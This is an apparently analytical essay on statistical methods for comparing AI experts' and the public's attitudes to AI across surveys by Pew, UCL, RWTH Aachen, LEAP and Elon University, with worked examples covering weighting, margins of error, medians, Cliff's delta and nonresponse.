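A country's wealth is a poor guide to its missing figure for concern about AI. South Korea, Japan, Australia and the US are all rich, but their figures for concern run from 16% to 50%. Poushter and colleagues did find a strong correlation of 0.81 between income per person and the share of people who have heard a lot about AI.

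### A model with country effects

When both groups answered in several countries, researchers can estimate the gap with a regression:

answer = a_c + b × X + error

Here X is 1 for an expert and 0 for a member of the public, a_c is the public's level in country c, and b is the gap between experts and the public. Each country has its own a_c, so Americans worrying more than Koreans no longer affects b. A country where only experts or only members of the public were surveyed doesn't help estimate b.

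This model assumes that the gap is the same in every country. If it isn't, b is an average across countries, with weights that depend on each country's sample sizes. In a simple regression, a country with n_E experts and n_P members of the public gets a weight of n_E × n_P ÷ (n_E + n_P).

Example (all numbers invented):

Country A has 400 experts and 1,000 members of the public, and its experts are 20 points less worried than its public. Country B has 40 experts and 1,000 members of the public, and its experts are 10 points more worried.

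| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries count equally | 50% | 50% | −5.0 |
| Standardisation to the experts' mix | 91% | 9% | −17.3 |
| Regression with country effects | 88% | 12% | −16.4 |

None of these approaches is wrong. The first describes the typical country and the second describes the typical expert. The third mainly reflects statistical precision, which makes it the hardest to describe, so an analyst who uses it should at least say which countries dominate the result.

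A more flexible model lets the gap vary between countries but pulls the estimates from small samples towards the average. If s is the standard error of a country's own gap and v is the typical amount by which true gaps vary around the average, the country's own result gets a weight of

v² ÷ (v² + s²)

and the average gets the rest. Country B's gap has a standard error of about 8 points, because it rests on 40 experts. Suppose that B and A are two of many countries in the survey, with an average gap of −16 points and true gaps that typically vary by 5 points. B's own result of +10 then gets a weight of only 28%, and its estimated gap becomes −9. Country A, with ten times as many experts, moves only from −20 to −19.

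That is sensible if B's surprising result is mostly noise. But if B really is different, perhaps because its public has seen few of AI's harms, the difference won't show in the model's estimates until somebody surveys more experts there.

Researchers can also add characteristics such as age and gender to the model, but this changes the question. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 47% of British women and 32% of British men were more concerned than excited. Of the UCL respondents, 81% were men and 18% women. If the UK public had that gender mix, the share more concerned than excited would fall from 39% to about 35%. Researchers can use the lower figure to help find out whether expertise itself goes with less worry. For a minister who wants to know how far the researchers' views are from the voters', 39% is the right comparison, because women's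 views are part of public opinion whether or not many women work in AI.

### Country of work and country of origin

The UCL survey asked where researchers work, so someone who grew up in Chengdu, took a doctorate in Toronto and now works in California counts as American. Many AI researchers have made similar moves. If opinions about AI form early in life, or come partly from family and the news at home, it may be better to compare researchers with the public in their country of origin.

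The choice can shift a standardised figure noticeably. Suppose that two-fifths of the US-based researchers in the UCL survey grew up in China or India. Giving them India's 19% in place of the American 50% would lower the standardised public by

0.10 × (50 − 19) = 3.1 points.

For most comparisons, the country of work is still the better choice. It determines which regulations apply to a researcher and which public bears the consequences of the research. Public samples also include immigrants, such as the people born abroad in Pew's American panel. Pew adjusts its weights for the share of Hispanic and Asian Americans who were born abroad, though it interviews only in English and Spanish. If a survey asks for both countries, the analyst can run the comparison with either one.

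An English-only questionnaire makes a worldwide sample less representative of the world than its list of countries suggests. UCL's invitation list had already narrowed the sample because, as O'Donovan and colleagues point out, the researchers on it had published in English. A researcher in Shanghai who writes only for Chinese-language journals had little chance of taking part. Researchers who did take part may have closer ties to colleagues abroad than those who didn't, and standardisation can't correct for this because it uses only the number of experts in each country.

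### How people in different countries use a scale

People in some countries avoid the ends of a rating scale, and people in others tend to agree with whatever statement they read. These habits can look like differences of opinion. In 15 of Pew's 25 countries, the most common answer was "equally concerned and excited". South Koreans chose it more often than Americans (61% against 38%). South Koreans may have mixed feelings, or they may prefer a middle answer.

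A rough check is to leave out the middle and look only at people who chose a side.

| Country | More concerned, among everyone | More concerned, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|
| US | 50% | 83% |
| UK | 39% | 75% |
| Germany | 29% | 63% |
| India | 19% | 54% |
| South Korea | 16% | 42% |

The order stays the same and the differences hardly shrink, so a preference for the middle answer doesn't explain why South Koreans seem calmer than Americans. The check is far from perfect, because people who choose a side may differ from those who don't.

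Comparing experts with the public in their own country partly protects against national differences in how people use rating scales. If Korean experts and the Korean public prefer the middle answer to a similar extent, much of the effect cancels when we subtract one group's result from the other's. This is another reason to compare Korean experts with Korean adults rather than American adults. Researchers can also ask everyone to rate the same few short stories about AI, such as one in which a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose. If respondents in one country rate a story as less worrying than respondents elsewhere do, researchers can adjust that country's other answers, provided that people understand the story in the same way.

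### LEAP's experts and its American public

LEAP's two groups also come from different places. Murphy and colleagues weight the public sample to match US adults, but they weight the experts to match the continents on their own list of invitees:

| Continent | Target share of experts |
|---|---|
| North America | 60% |
| Europe | 23% |
| Asia | 14% |
| Other regions | 3% |

After weighting, 62% of the experts in the first wave lived in North America. The weighting targets do not separate the US from Canada, and some panel members work for a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. So people outside the US made up at least 38% of the expert weight in that wave, and probably a little more.

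The mismatch in countries affects forecasts differently from concern. When Pew asks about AI in daily life, a Korean and an American can give different answers and both be right, because they are describing different lives. When LEAP asks whether AI will cause a serious harm event by 2050, the outcome is the same wherever the respondent lives, though experts in Berlin and Boston could still predict it differently. Other LEAP questions are about the US, such as the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI. On those questions, the American public is predicting what will happen in its own country, while many of the experts live elsewhere.

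For the serious harm event, the Forecasting Research Institute publishes one median for all the experts, 62%, and one for the public, 35%, without a split by country. Could American experts alone have given the same figure as the American public? Suppose first that these were averages and that American experts had 60% of the weight. If the Americans averaged 35%, the other experts would have to average

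(62 − 0.60 × 35) ÷ 0.40 = 102.5%,

which is impossible.

The American median can differ more from the whole panel's median, but only within limits. Half of the American experts gave a forecast at or below the American median, and half gave one at or above it. If Americans have 60% of the panel's weight, at least 30% of the panel's weight is therefore on each side of the American median, counting people exactly at the median on both sides. The American median must then lie between the panel's 30th and 70th percentiles. If Americans have only half the weight, the range is the 25th to the 75th percentile.

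This gives a test that doesn't require knowing each expert's country. If Americans make up at least half of the panel and three-quarters of the experts' weight lies on forecasts above 35%, then the median American expert also gave the event a higher probability than the American public did, whatever experts elsewhere thought. The test wouldn't work for the UK researchers in the UCL survey, because they make up only 11% of the sample and their median could lie almost anywhere.

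The test can confirm the direction of the gap but not its size. To measure the size, the Forecasting Research Institute would need to publish a median for experts who live in the US. About half of the 339 panelists do, so the median would be based on roughly 170 people if everyone answered, which is enough for a usable figure.

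## Computing the gap and its uncertainty

After aligning the question, samples, dates and countries, an analyst can compute the gap by subtracting one group's figure from the other's. The reliability of the result depends on sampling error, how the analyst summarises each group's answers, and who answered.

### A gap between two percentages

McClain and colleagues asked experts and adults what impact AI would have on the US over the next 20 years. A very or somewhat positive impact was expected by 56% of experts and 17% of adults, a gap of 39 percentage points.

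At the usual 95% confidence level, the expert survey has a margin of error of 3.1 points and the public survey one of 1.6. The margin for the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(3.1² + 1.6²) = 3.5 points

The gap therefore runs from 35.5 to 42.5 points. Adding the two surveys' margins would give a margin of 4.7 points, which overstates the uncertainty because the surveys are unlikely to both miss by their full margins in opposite directions.

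Pew's margin of error for the public accounts for weighting, but its margin for experts includes no allowance for an imperfect sample, even though the expert sample is the weaker of the two. A simple random sample of n people has a margin of about 98 ÷ √n points. For 5,410 adults that would be 1.3, but Pew gives 1.6 because weighting makes a sample less precise. For 1,013 experts the formula gives 3.1, exactly Pew's figure.

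The 3.1-point margin for Pew's 1,013 experts is calculated as if they had responded at random, but they chose whether to answer. If enthusiasts were more likely to reply, inviting four times as many people would halve the margin without reducing this bias. An analyst who thinks the bias could shift the expert figure by up to 10 points either way should widen the range for the gap to 39 ± 13.5 points. The 10-point allowance is a judgement, but leaving it out amounts to assuming there is no bias.

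### Checking a published interval

When a survey reports averages instead of percentages, the margin of error for each group is about 1.96 × SD ÷ √n, where SD is the standard deviation of the group's answers. Readers can use this formula to check published intervals, and two of the paired surveys show why such checks are needed.

Brauner and colleagues asked how likely various AI scenarios were to come true within ten years, and converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. The experts averaged 25.2, with an interval from 13.1 to 37.3, and the public averaged 12.7, with an interval from 8.8 to 16.7. The gap is 12.5, with a combined margin of ±12.7, so its interval includes zero. Yet the significance test in the same table gives a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce such a gap.

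The intervals seem to be too wide. They use a standard deviation of about 67 points, which is plausible for single ratings, but each person rated 15 scenarios, and people's averages vary much less than their single ratings. The published test statistic (F = 18.6) implies a margin of

1.96 × 12.5 ÷ √18.6 = 5.7 points,

so the gap is clearly above zero.

The 95% intervals for LEAP's first wave look too narrow. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario for AI progress, and the average member of the public predicted 26%. Murphy and colleagues give intervals of 22.1% to 23.7% for experts and 25.5% to 26.4% for the public. But the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 10% to 30%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 15 points. Even with all 339 experts, the margin would be 1.6 points, twice the published 0.8. The public's margin also comes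 out at twice the published figure. Perhaps the published intervals cover one standard error on each side instead of the roughly two required for a 95% interval. With the wider margins, the gap is 3 ± 1.8 points, so the public's average is still higher than the experts'.

### Medians, means and round numbers

Researchers usually compare probability forecasts by their medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for a serious AI-caused harm event by 2050 are 62% for experts and 35% for the public, a gap of 27 percentage points.

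Ten invented forecasts of a rare disaster show what can happen with means.

| | Forecasts | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% | 2% | 13.8% |
| Public | 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% | 5% | 8.4% |

The experts' median risk estimate is 3 percentage points lower than the public's, but their mean is 5.4 points higher, entirely because one expert answered 60%. If that expert had answered 25%, the experts' mean would have been 6.8%, below the public's, and their median would still have been 2%.

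The median is stable, but a reader who sees only "2%" won't learn that one expert in five expects a disaster. Publishing the quartiles as well would help. Means also have an advantage when each person's answers must total 100%, because the means will total 100% too, while the medians may not. Murphy and colleagues reported means for the three progress scenarios for this reason.

Round numbers cause a different problem, because the median may stay the same when many people change their answers, then jump when a few more do. People tend to give probabilities such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and few write 47%. Suppose that of 100 experts, 40 answer below 50%, 20 answer exactly 50% and 40 answer above it. If nine of those above 50% moved below it, the median would stay at 50%. If 11 moved, it would fall to the next popular answer, perhaps 40%.

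One reassuring result about LEAP's sample is that weighting left the experts' median unchanged on the typical question in each early wave. This result is weaker where many experts gave the same round number, because the median could then stay the same even if the weights shifted opinion on both sides of it.

An analyst can also compare the share of each group above some threshold, but must then decide how to count people who answer exactly at the threshold. Murphy and colleagues estimated the share who expected AI to solve at least 90% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2030. They calculated the share twice, first including people who answered exactly 90% and then leaving them out of the count, and averaged the two results, which counts each of those people as half. This gave 23% of experts and 6% of the public.

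### An interval for a difference of medians

The square-root rule needs a margin for each median, and medians have no formula as simple as the one for percentages. Resampling, also known as the bootstrap, avoids the problem by using the collected answers as a stand-in for the population:

1. Draw an answer at random from the expert sample, put it back, and repeat until there are as many draws as experts.
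2. Do the same with the public sample.
3. Subtract the public's median from the experts'.
4. Repeat all this 10,000 times, sort the differences, and discard the lowest 250 and the highest 250.

The remaining differences span a 95% interval. For the ten invented forecasts, the gap is −3 points and the interval runs from −18 to +55, so five people per group are too few to show whether the groups differ. The upper end is so high because the expert who answered 60% becomes the median in about 6% of the draws.

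In a weighted survey, the analyst should redo the raking within every resample, because the weights depend on which respondents are in it. If nearly every resample gives 50% for one group and 30% for the other, the interval shrinks to a single value, 20 points, which reflects people's habit of rounding more than certainty about the gap.

For large samples, a median's margin of error is roughly 0.98 ÷ (d × √n) points, where n is the sample size and d is the share of the group that answers at each percentage point near the median. Suppose 250 experts and 1,200 members of the public answered LEAP's question about the harm event, and d was 1% in both groups. The margins would be 6.2 and 2.8 points, and the gap would be 27 ± 7 points. The real margin could be larger or smaller, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Like Pew's margin, this one doesn't account for the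 experts who declined to take part.

### Comparing every expert with every member of the public

Another way to summarise a gap is to pair each expert with each member of the public and see whose answer is higher. The ten invented forecasts make 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The expert's forecast is higher in 6 of them and lower in 16, and 3 are ties. Cliff's delta is the difference between wins and losses as a share of all pairs:

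(6 − 16) ÷ 25 = −0.40

Delta is 1 if every expert gave a higher answer than every member of the public, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 if experts gave the higher answer in as many expert-public pairs as the public did. The size of each difference doesn't matter, so changing 60% to 25% leaves delta at −0.40.

The Mann–Whitney test measures how easily chance could produce such an imbalance. The ten forecasts can be dealt five to each group in 252 ways, and 86 of these are at least as lopsided as the real one, in either direction. The p-value is therefore 86 ÷ 252 = 0.34, so these ten people provide too little evidence to conclude that the groups differ. Because the test uses the whole set of answers, it can also find a difference between groups with identical medians.

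Delta shows how much two groups' answers overlap, which a comparison of medians does not. When LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2030, the median expert answered 20% and the median member of the public 12%. Delta was 0.26, which means that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would give a higher answer than a randomly chosen member of the public in 63% of pairs and a lower one in 37%. The two groups' answers therefore overlap a great deal, even though the experts' median is two-thirds higher.

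The p-value can't replace delta as a measure of the gap's size, because it also depends on how many people answered. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of sales of newly approved drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. On one version of the question, delta between experts and the roughly 60 superforecasters was 0.14, with a p-value of 0.084. On another, delta between experts and the roughly 1,400 members of the public was −0.14, with a p-value below 0.001. An analyst who looked only at p-values would report a gap between experts and the public but not between experts and superforecasters, although the two deltas were equal in size.

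Delta also works for ordered verbal answers. On Pew's question about AI's impact, 56% of experts expected a positive impact, 23% an equally positive and negative one, and 15% a negative one. The public's figures were 17%, 33% and 35%. Excluding people who were unsure, the expert gives the more positive answer in 57.7% of expert-public pairs and the less positive one in 14.3%, so delta is 0.43. Delta uses all three answers, whereas the 39-point gap uses only the positive ones.

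LEAP reports weighted medians but, in the results from its first three waves, calculates both delta and the Mann–Whitney test without weights. A line that gives medians of 20% and 12% beside a delta of 0.26 therefore mixes weighted medians with an unweighted delta. The weighted and unweighted samples differ noticeably, for instance in the share of experts with ties to Effective Altruism. Murphy and colleagues plan to add the weights. This is easy for delta, since each pair can be counted in proportion to the product of the two people's weights. In the invented example, halving the weight of the expert who answered 60% changes delta from −0.40 to −0.56.

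### How much of Pew's gap comes from gender

Pew's experts were 74% men and 21% women, while the public is split about evenly. Men were more optimistic than women in both groups.

| Expect a positive impact | Men | Women | Men and women equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 63% | 36% | 49.5% |
| Public | 22% | 12% | 17% |
| Gap | 41 points | 24 points | 32.5 points |

If women had made up half of the expert sample, the gap would have been 32.5 points instead of 39. Some of the published gap therefore comes from the shortage of women among the experts. How much depends on whether the analyst adjusts the gender mix of the experts or of the public.

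Kitagawa's method, named after the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, treats the groups symmetrically. Let s_E and s_P be the shares of experts and of the public who belong to some category, such as men, and E and P the two groups' answers within it. Then

composition = sum over categories of (s_E − s_P) × (E + P) ÷ 2
remainder = sum over categories of (E − P) × (s_E + s_P) ÷ 2

The two parts always add up to the full gap. Leaving aside the 5% of experts who are in neither category, 77.9% of Pew's experts were men. With men at 50% of the public, the difference in shares is 0.279, so

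composition = 0.279 × 42.5 − 0.279 × 24 = 5.2 points
remainder = 41 × 0.639 + 24 × 0.361 = 34.9 points

The total is 40 points, one more than the published gap, because of rounding and the experts left out.

| Method | Composition | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Give the experts the public's gender mix | 7.5 | 32.5 |
| Give the public the experts' gender mix | 2.8 | 37.2 |
| Kitagawa's method | 5.2 | 34.9 |

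Gender composition accounts for between 7% and 19% of the gap, depending on the method. The methods differ because the difference between men and women is 27 points among experts and only 10 among the public. Gender matters less for concern, where Kitagawa's method attributes to it about 3 points of the 37-point gap in the share who are more concerned than excited.

Reweighting to an equal mix of men and women also makes the expert figure less precise, because only about 213 of Pew's experts were women and their answers now supply half of it. The figure's margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.8 points, and the adjusted gap is 32.5 ± 4.1 points.

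Age makes little difference. The share of experts who expected a positive impact was 57% among those under 30, 56% among those aged 30 to 44 and 54% among older experts, so reweighting by age would keep the overall share between 54% and 57%. Race and ethnicity matter about as much as gender. Half of Pew's experts were Asian and 32% were White. Among the public, 31% of English-speaking Asian adults expected a positive impact, compared with 15% of White adults. If the public had the experts' racial and ethnic mix, its figure would rise to about 24% and the gap would fall to 32 points. Pew had too few Black and Hispanic experts to report their views, so the experts can't be reweighted to match the public's mix.

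These adjustments cannot be added together, because the same people may account for several of them. Adjusting for all the traits at once requires each respondent's answers.

### Traits that help decide who becomes an expert

The unadjusted gap is enough to describe how far experts' views are from the public's. An analyst who wants to know whether expertise changes people's minds has more reason to adjust, but only for traits that came before the expertise, such as gender and age. A job at an AI company doesn't qualify, because it is often a result of becoming an expert and may be one of the ways expertise changes opinions. Education is harder to classify because many experts gained their expertise through a degree. Among Pew's experts, 86% had a postgraduate degree. Comparing them only with similarly educated adults removes some effects of schooling in general, but it may also remove part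 of the effect of expertise.

Even adjusting for gender doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. The calculation assumes that if more women worked in AI, they would share the views of the women already there, which may not be true. If the women on Pew's list were more likely than the men to come from ethics conferences, giving women more weight would also give ethics researchers more weight, and some of the apparent effect of gender would be an effect of field. Pew could check this by comparing men and women from the same conference.

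Career choice also complicates the comparison. Someone who loved computers at 15 is more likely to become an AI researcher, and more likely to expect good things from AI regardless of training. Matching on age and gender doesn't remove the effect of that early enthusiasm on the gap. To remove it, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they trained.

The available data often limit how closely the samples can be matched. Brauner and colleagues asked both groups for their age and gender, but asked only the public about education and attitudes to technology, and only the experts about experience and publications. Their experts had a median age of 36.5 and included just 25 women, while the public had a median age of 51 and was about half women. Weighting the experts to an equal gender mix would make half of their average depend on those 25 women. Brauner and colleagues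 repeated part of their analysis with random subsets of 110 members of the public and got similar results. This shows that the unequal sample sizes didn't produce the findings, but it doesn't correct for age or gender, because a random subset has about the same age and gender mix as the full public sample.

### How far the assumptions can move the gap

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under other defensible assumptions. For Pew's question on AI's impact, it could look like this:

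| Change to the calculation | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| None | 39 |
| "Not sure" answers left out | 39 |
| Public opinion moved 3.8 points before most experts answered | 35 to 43 |
| Experts at universities and at companies count equally, others left out | 42 |
| Men and women count equally among experts | 32.5 |
| Public has the experts' racial and ethnic mix | 32 |
| Public is 12 points more positive, as a more international public might be | 27 |

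The date row assumes that opinion moved as fast as it did in 2023, and it covers only the mismatch within 2024. It doesn't show whether the gap has changed since, but LEAP can help with that for some questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's eighth wave repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, so analysts can compare the gap at two dates.

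The last row is the most speculative. Replacing the American public with a mix of national publics that matches the countries of UCL's researchers lowered the share who were more concerned than excited by 12 points, and the row is based on the assumption that optimism would rise by as much. It matters only to readers who want to generalise beyond the US.

Together, the unfavourable assumptions about date, country and gender reduce the gap to about 17 points. This calculation omits the racial and ethnic mix because it overlaps with country. Experts are still clearly more positive than the public, provided that the experts who didn't answer think like those who did.

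To test that condition, ask how different the non-respondents would have to be to close the gap. With r as the share who responded,

required difference = gap ÷ (1 − r)

Pew's response rate among the experts it approached was 12.8%, so for nonresponse to explain the whole 39-point gap, respondents and non-respondents would have to differ by 39 ÷ 0.872 = 45 points. Only 11% of non-respondents would then expect a positive impact, a smaller share than among the public, which is hard to believe. By comparison, male and female experts differed by 27 points, and experts at companies and universities by 8.

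If the gap is 17 points, however, a difference of 19 points between respondents and non-respondents is enough to close it. That is smaller than the difference between male and female experts, so it is much less far-fetched. All the unfavourable assumptions would have to hold at once, and the non-respondents would have to be the gloomier group, but an analyst can't rule this out from the published figures.

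Small gaps are far more fragile. For instance, 70% of Pew's experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. This 4-point gap exceeds the sampling margin of 3.5 points, so it would probably pass a standard significance test. But it would disappear if the share who were highly concerned was 4.6 points higher among experts who answered than among those who didn't.

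Non-respondents matter even more for medians. About 7% of the people on LEAP's original lists took part. For the median of the whole list to fall from 62% to the public's 35% on the harm question, between 50% and 54% of the non-respondents would have to give the event a probability of 35% or less, whatever the exact spread of the respondents' forecasts. Their median would therefore need to be at or slightly below the public's. Weighting complicates the actual calculation but provides no information about the non-respondents' forecasts.

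Survey organisations can narrow this uncertainty with data they already have. Pew could compare the experts who answered at once with those who needed three reminders. If optimism fell with each reminder, the people who never answered may well have been less optimistic still. The gift-card test offers a similar comparison, but its 400 invitations probably produced too few answers to detect a difference unless it was large. A better check would be to pick 200 non-respondents at random, offer them much more money, and ask them only the two or three most important questions.

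## What paired surveys find about concern, risks and benefits

In surveys, experts are usually less concerned than the public about AI overall. The gap often shrinks or disappears on questions about particular harms, and experts are sometimes more worried.

Elon University in the US, like Pew, UCL and RWTH Aachen, has compared expert and public views on AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2024) combines a national opinion survey with a canvassing of technology experts around the world to compare what the two groups expect AI to have done by 2040. The four surveys differ in how closely their expert and public groups match.

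| Survey | Experts | Public | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 1,013 in the US, August–October 2024 | 5,410 in the US, August 2024 | Same wording |
| UCL | 4,260 in 92 countries, June–July 2024 | UK adults, 2023 | Some copied from public surveys |
| Aachen | 119, of whom 77 live in Germany | 1,100 in Germany | Same scenarios, in English for experts and German for the public |
| Elon | 328 worldwide, October–November 2023 | US adults, late 2023 | Similar wording |

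Pew's expert and public surveys are the most closely matched, although most of its experts answered about two months after the public. In the Aachen survey by Brauner and colleagues, the largest group of experts outside Germany was ten people in the Netherlands. The description of the samples gives no field dates, but a first version of the paper appeared in 2024, so the answers date from that year or earlier. The peer-reviewed article, *Charting the AI perception gap*, came out in April 2026. Its public sample has 1,100 people after careless answers were removed, although the abstract gives 1,110.

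### Overall concern

McClain and colleagues asked both groups how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% | −36 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% | +36 |

The 36-point gap is about ten times its sampling margin. But respondents were comparing two feelings, so someone very concerned about AI could still answer "more excited". In the same survey, 70% of experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, while only 15% were more concerned than excited overall. At least 55% of experts were therefore highly concerned about this harm without being more concerned than excited overall. The equivalent minimum for the public is 15%.

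O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked researchers whether the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. Only 9% thought so, compared with 28% of the UK public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Another 87% of researchers and 57% of the public thought the benefits were at least as great as the risks. The remaining 4% of researchers and 15% of the public gave neither answer. If they are excluded, the shares who thought the risks were greater are 9% and 33%, and the gap widens from 19 points to about 24.

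This comparison uses surveys from different countries and dates, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But the check on UK-based researchers and the stability of US opinion from August 2023 to August 2024 suggest that its direction is fairly reliable.

Brauner and colleagues measured attitudes in more detail. They showed each participant 15 scenarios, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. Some were plausible, such as AI creating many jobs, and others more speculative, such as AI considering humans a threat. Participants rated each scenario on five scales:

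- how likely it was;
- how risky it would be for them personally;
- how harmful it would be for society;
- how useful it would be;
- how positive or negative it would be overall, which Brauner and colleagues call its value.

Each scale had six points and no neutral midpoint. On a range from −100 to +100, the points are −100, −60, −20, 20, 60 and 100. Brauner and colleagues left the ratings of harm to society out of the analysis because they followed the ratings of personal risk so closely. The published gap in risk is therefore about personal risk.

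| Average rating | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 | −15.4 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 | +20.5 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 | +15.7 |

The published test statistics imply margins of error of 6 to 7 points for these gaps, so none of them is likely to be due to chance. Even the experts' average value is slightly below zero, but a list of scenarios with more medical uses and fewer disasters would probably have raised both groups' averages.

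### A larger gap on benefits than on risks

In the Aachen ratings, experts and the public differ more about AI's benefits than about its risks. Other surveys show the same pattern. On Pew's question about AI's impact on the US, the gap was 39 points for a positive impact and 20 for a negative one. Less than 1% of UCL's researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the UK public.

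The survey of AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard gives the clearest picture, because its attitude profiles separate perceived risk from perceived benefit. O'Donovan and colleagues report these shares:

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
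| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

If "sceptical" people see high risks and low benefits, and "positive" people see the reverse, we can add up the profiles:

high risks: 40.9 + 9.5 = 50% of scientists, 21.2 + 25.3 = 47% of the public
high benefits: 40.9 + 20.6 = 62% of scientists, 21.2 + 4.4 = 26% of the public

On this reading, scientists are about as likely as the public to see high risks and more than twice as likely to see high benefits. But almost half the public falls into the ambiguous profile, and some of those people may lean towards seeing high risks, which weakens the calculation. O'Donovan and colleagues also don't report which countries the two samples came from or when people were surveyed, so their summary doesn't show how well the groups match.

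A headline that experts are "less worried" can therefore mislead. Many of them seem to see serious risks, but expect more in return.

### Agreement and disagreement on particular harms

McClain and colleagues also asked how concerned people were about specific effects of AI.

| Extremely or very concerned about | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 25% | 56% | −31 |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% | −20 |
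| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| People getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | +4 |

The public was also more worried than experts about the misuse of personal data and about AI impersonating people, though about 60% of experts were highly concerned about data misuse and roughly two-thirds about impersonation. Only about one person in ten in either group expected AI to have a positive effect on elections.

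UCL's researchers and the UK public chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction. The shared ranking suggests that the two groups have similar harms in mind, though the share choosing each harm may differ. Jensen and colleagues (2024), cited by Brauner and colleagues, also found shared concerns in interviews with 25 members of the US public and 20 AI experts. Both groups criticised a lack of transparency, development for profit, and the risk of greater inequality.

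The experts Elon University surveyed were more pessimistic than the public about most of the topics in the table below. The figures come from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* and show the share of each group that expected AI's impact by 2040 to be more negative than positive.

| Area | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth inequality | 70% | 37% | +33 |
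| Politics and elections | 67% | 51% | +16 |
| Privacy | 79% | 66% | +13 |
| Basic human rights | 54% | 41% | +13 |
| Civility in society | 52% | 40% | +12 |
| Relationships with others | 46% | 46% | 0 |
| Employment opportunities | 43% | 55% | −12 |

The accompanying text describes experts as more worried than the public about relationships, but the two figures are the same.

This appears to contradict the other surveys, most likely because of the choice of experts. Elon University invited business and policy leaders, analysts and activists as well as developers and researchers, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research methodologies*. People who study what technology does to society, or campaign about it, may well expect more harm than people who write machine-learning papers. Elon describes the canvassing as non-scientific. The table also lists only areas that ranked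 among the top concerns of both groups. Experts were less worried than the public about schools and colleges, and more hopeful about access to accurate information and about leisure. On topics put only to the experts, 48% expected a mainly positive effect on city life and 10% a mainly negative one, but for warfare the figures were 14% and 61%.

The public is clearly more worried than experts about jobs in both the Elon and Pew surveys. Jobs produce the largest gap in Pew's table. In Elon's, experts are gloomier than the public about inequality, politics and privacy, but not about jobs.

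The Aachen scenarios help explain why. The table gives the experts' average first and the public's second.

| Scenario: within ten years, AI | Likelihood | Personal risk | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 3 / −34 |
| drives cars independently | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 50 / 4 |
| knows everything about me | 35 / 44 | 74 / 61 | −63 / −47 |
| escapes human control | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −51 / −46 |
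| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |

Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so an expert figure typically has a margin of error of around 25 points, and only the largest gaps in the table mean much.

The experts thought it at least as likely as the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, and rated the personal risk about the same. Yet the experts were neutral overall about this outcome, while the public disliked it. Perhaps the experts were thinking of dull jobs that people wouldn't miss, or expected new jobs to replace the old ones. Either explanation fits Pew's finding that fewer experts than adults expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs.

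Experts and the public differ about extinction mainly in how likely they think it is. The experts considered it very unlikely that AI would destroy humanity within ten years, and the public was much less sure. Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative about this scenario than the experts did, but their table shows the reverse, with the experts at −81 and the public at −43.

Experts rated the personal risk from AI destroying humanity at 31 and the risk from AI knowing everything about them at 74. They probably rated extinction lower because they thought it very unlikely, not because they thought dying would be less bad than losing their privacy. If so, the risk scale mixes how bad an event would be with how likely it is.

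### The 3% who worry most about existential risk

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI, 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. More common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

The 3% figure is sometimes useful in an argument about priorities, but it isn't an estimate of the probability of extinction. It is a share of people, and it would be the same in both of these invented groups of 100 researchers:

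- Everyone puts the chance of extinction at 10%. Three of them worry about it most, and 97 worry more about misinformation because it is already happening. The average probability is 10%.
- Three people put the chance at 50% and worry about it most. The other 97 put it at zero. The average probability is 1.5%.

The figure also depends on how existential risk is defined. O'Donovan and colleagues counted it separately from "alignment and control" (4.0%), the worry that AI won't follow human values or stay under human control, and from advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). An answer could belong to up to three categories, so the percentages can't be added. Together, the five categories would cover 4% of answers if they overlapped as much as possible and 12% if they didn't overlap at all. A broader definition could therefore more than triple the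 figure, although existential risk would still be a minority concern.

Researchers' answers varied with their expectations about AGI. Existential risk or alignment was the top worry for 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the top worry for 2% and 10%, respectively.

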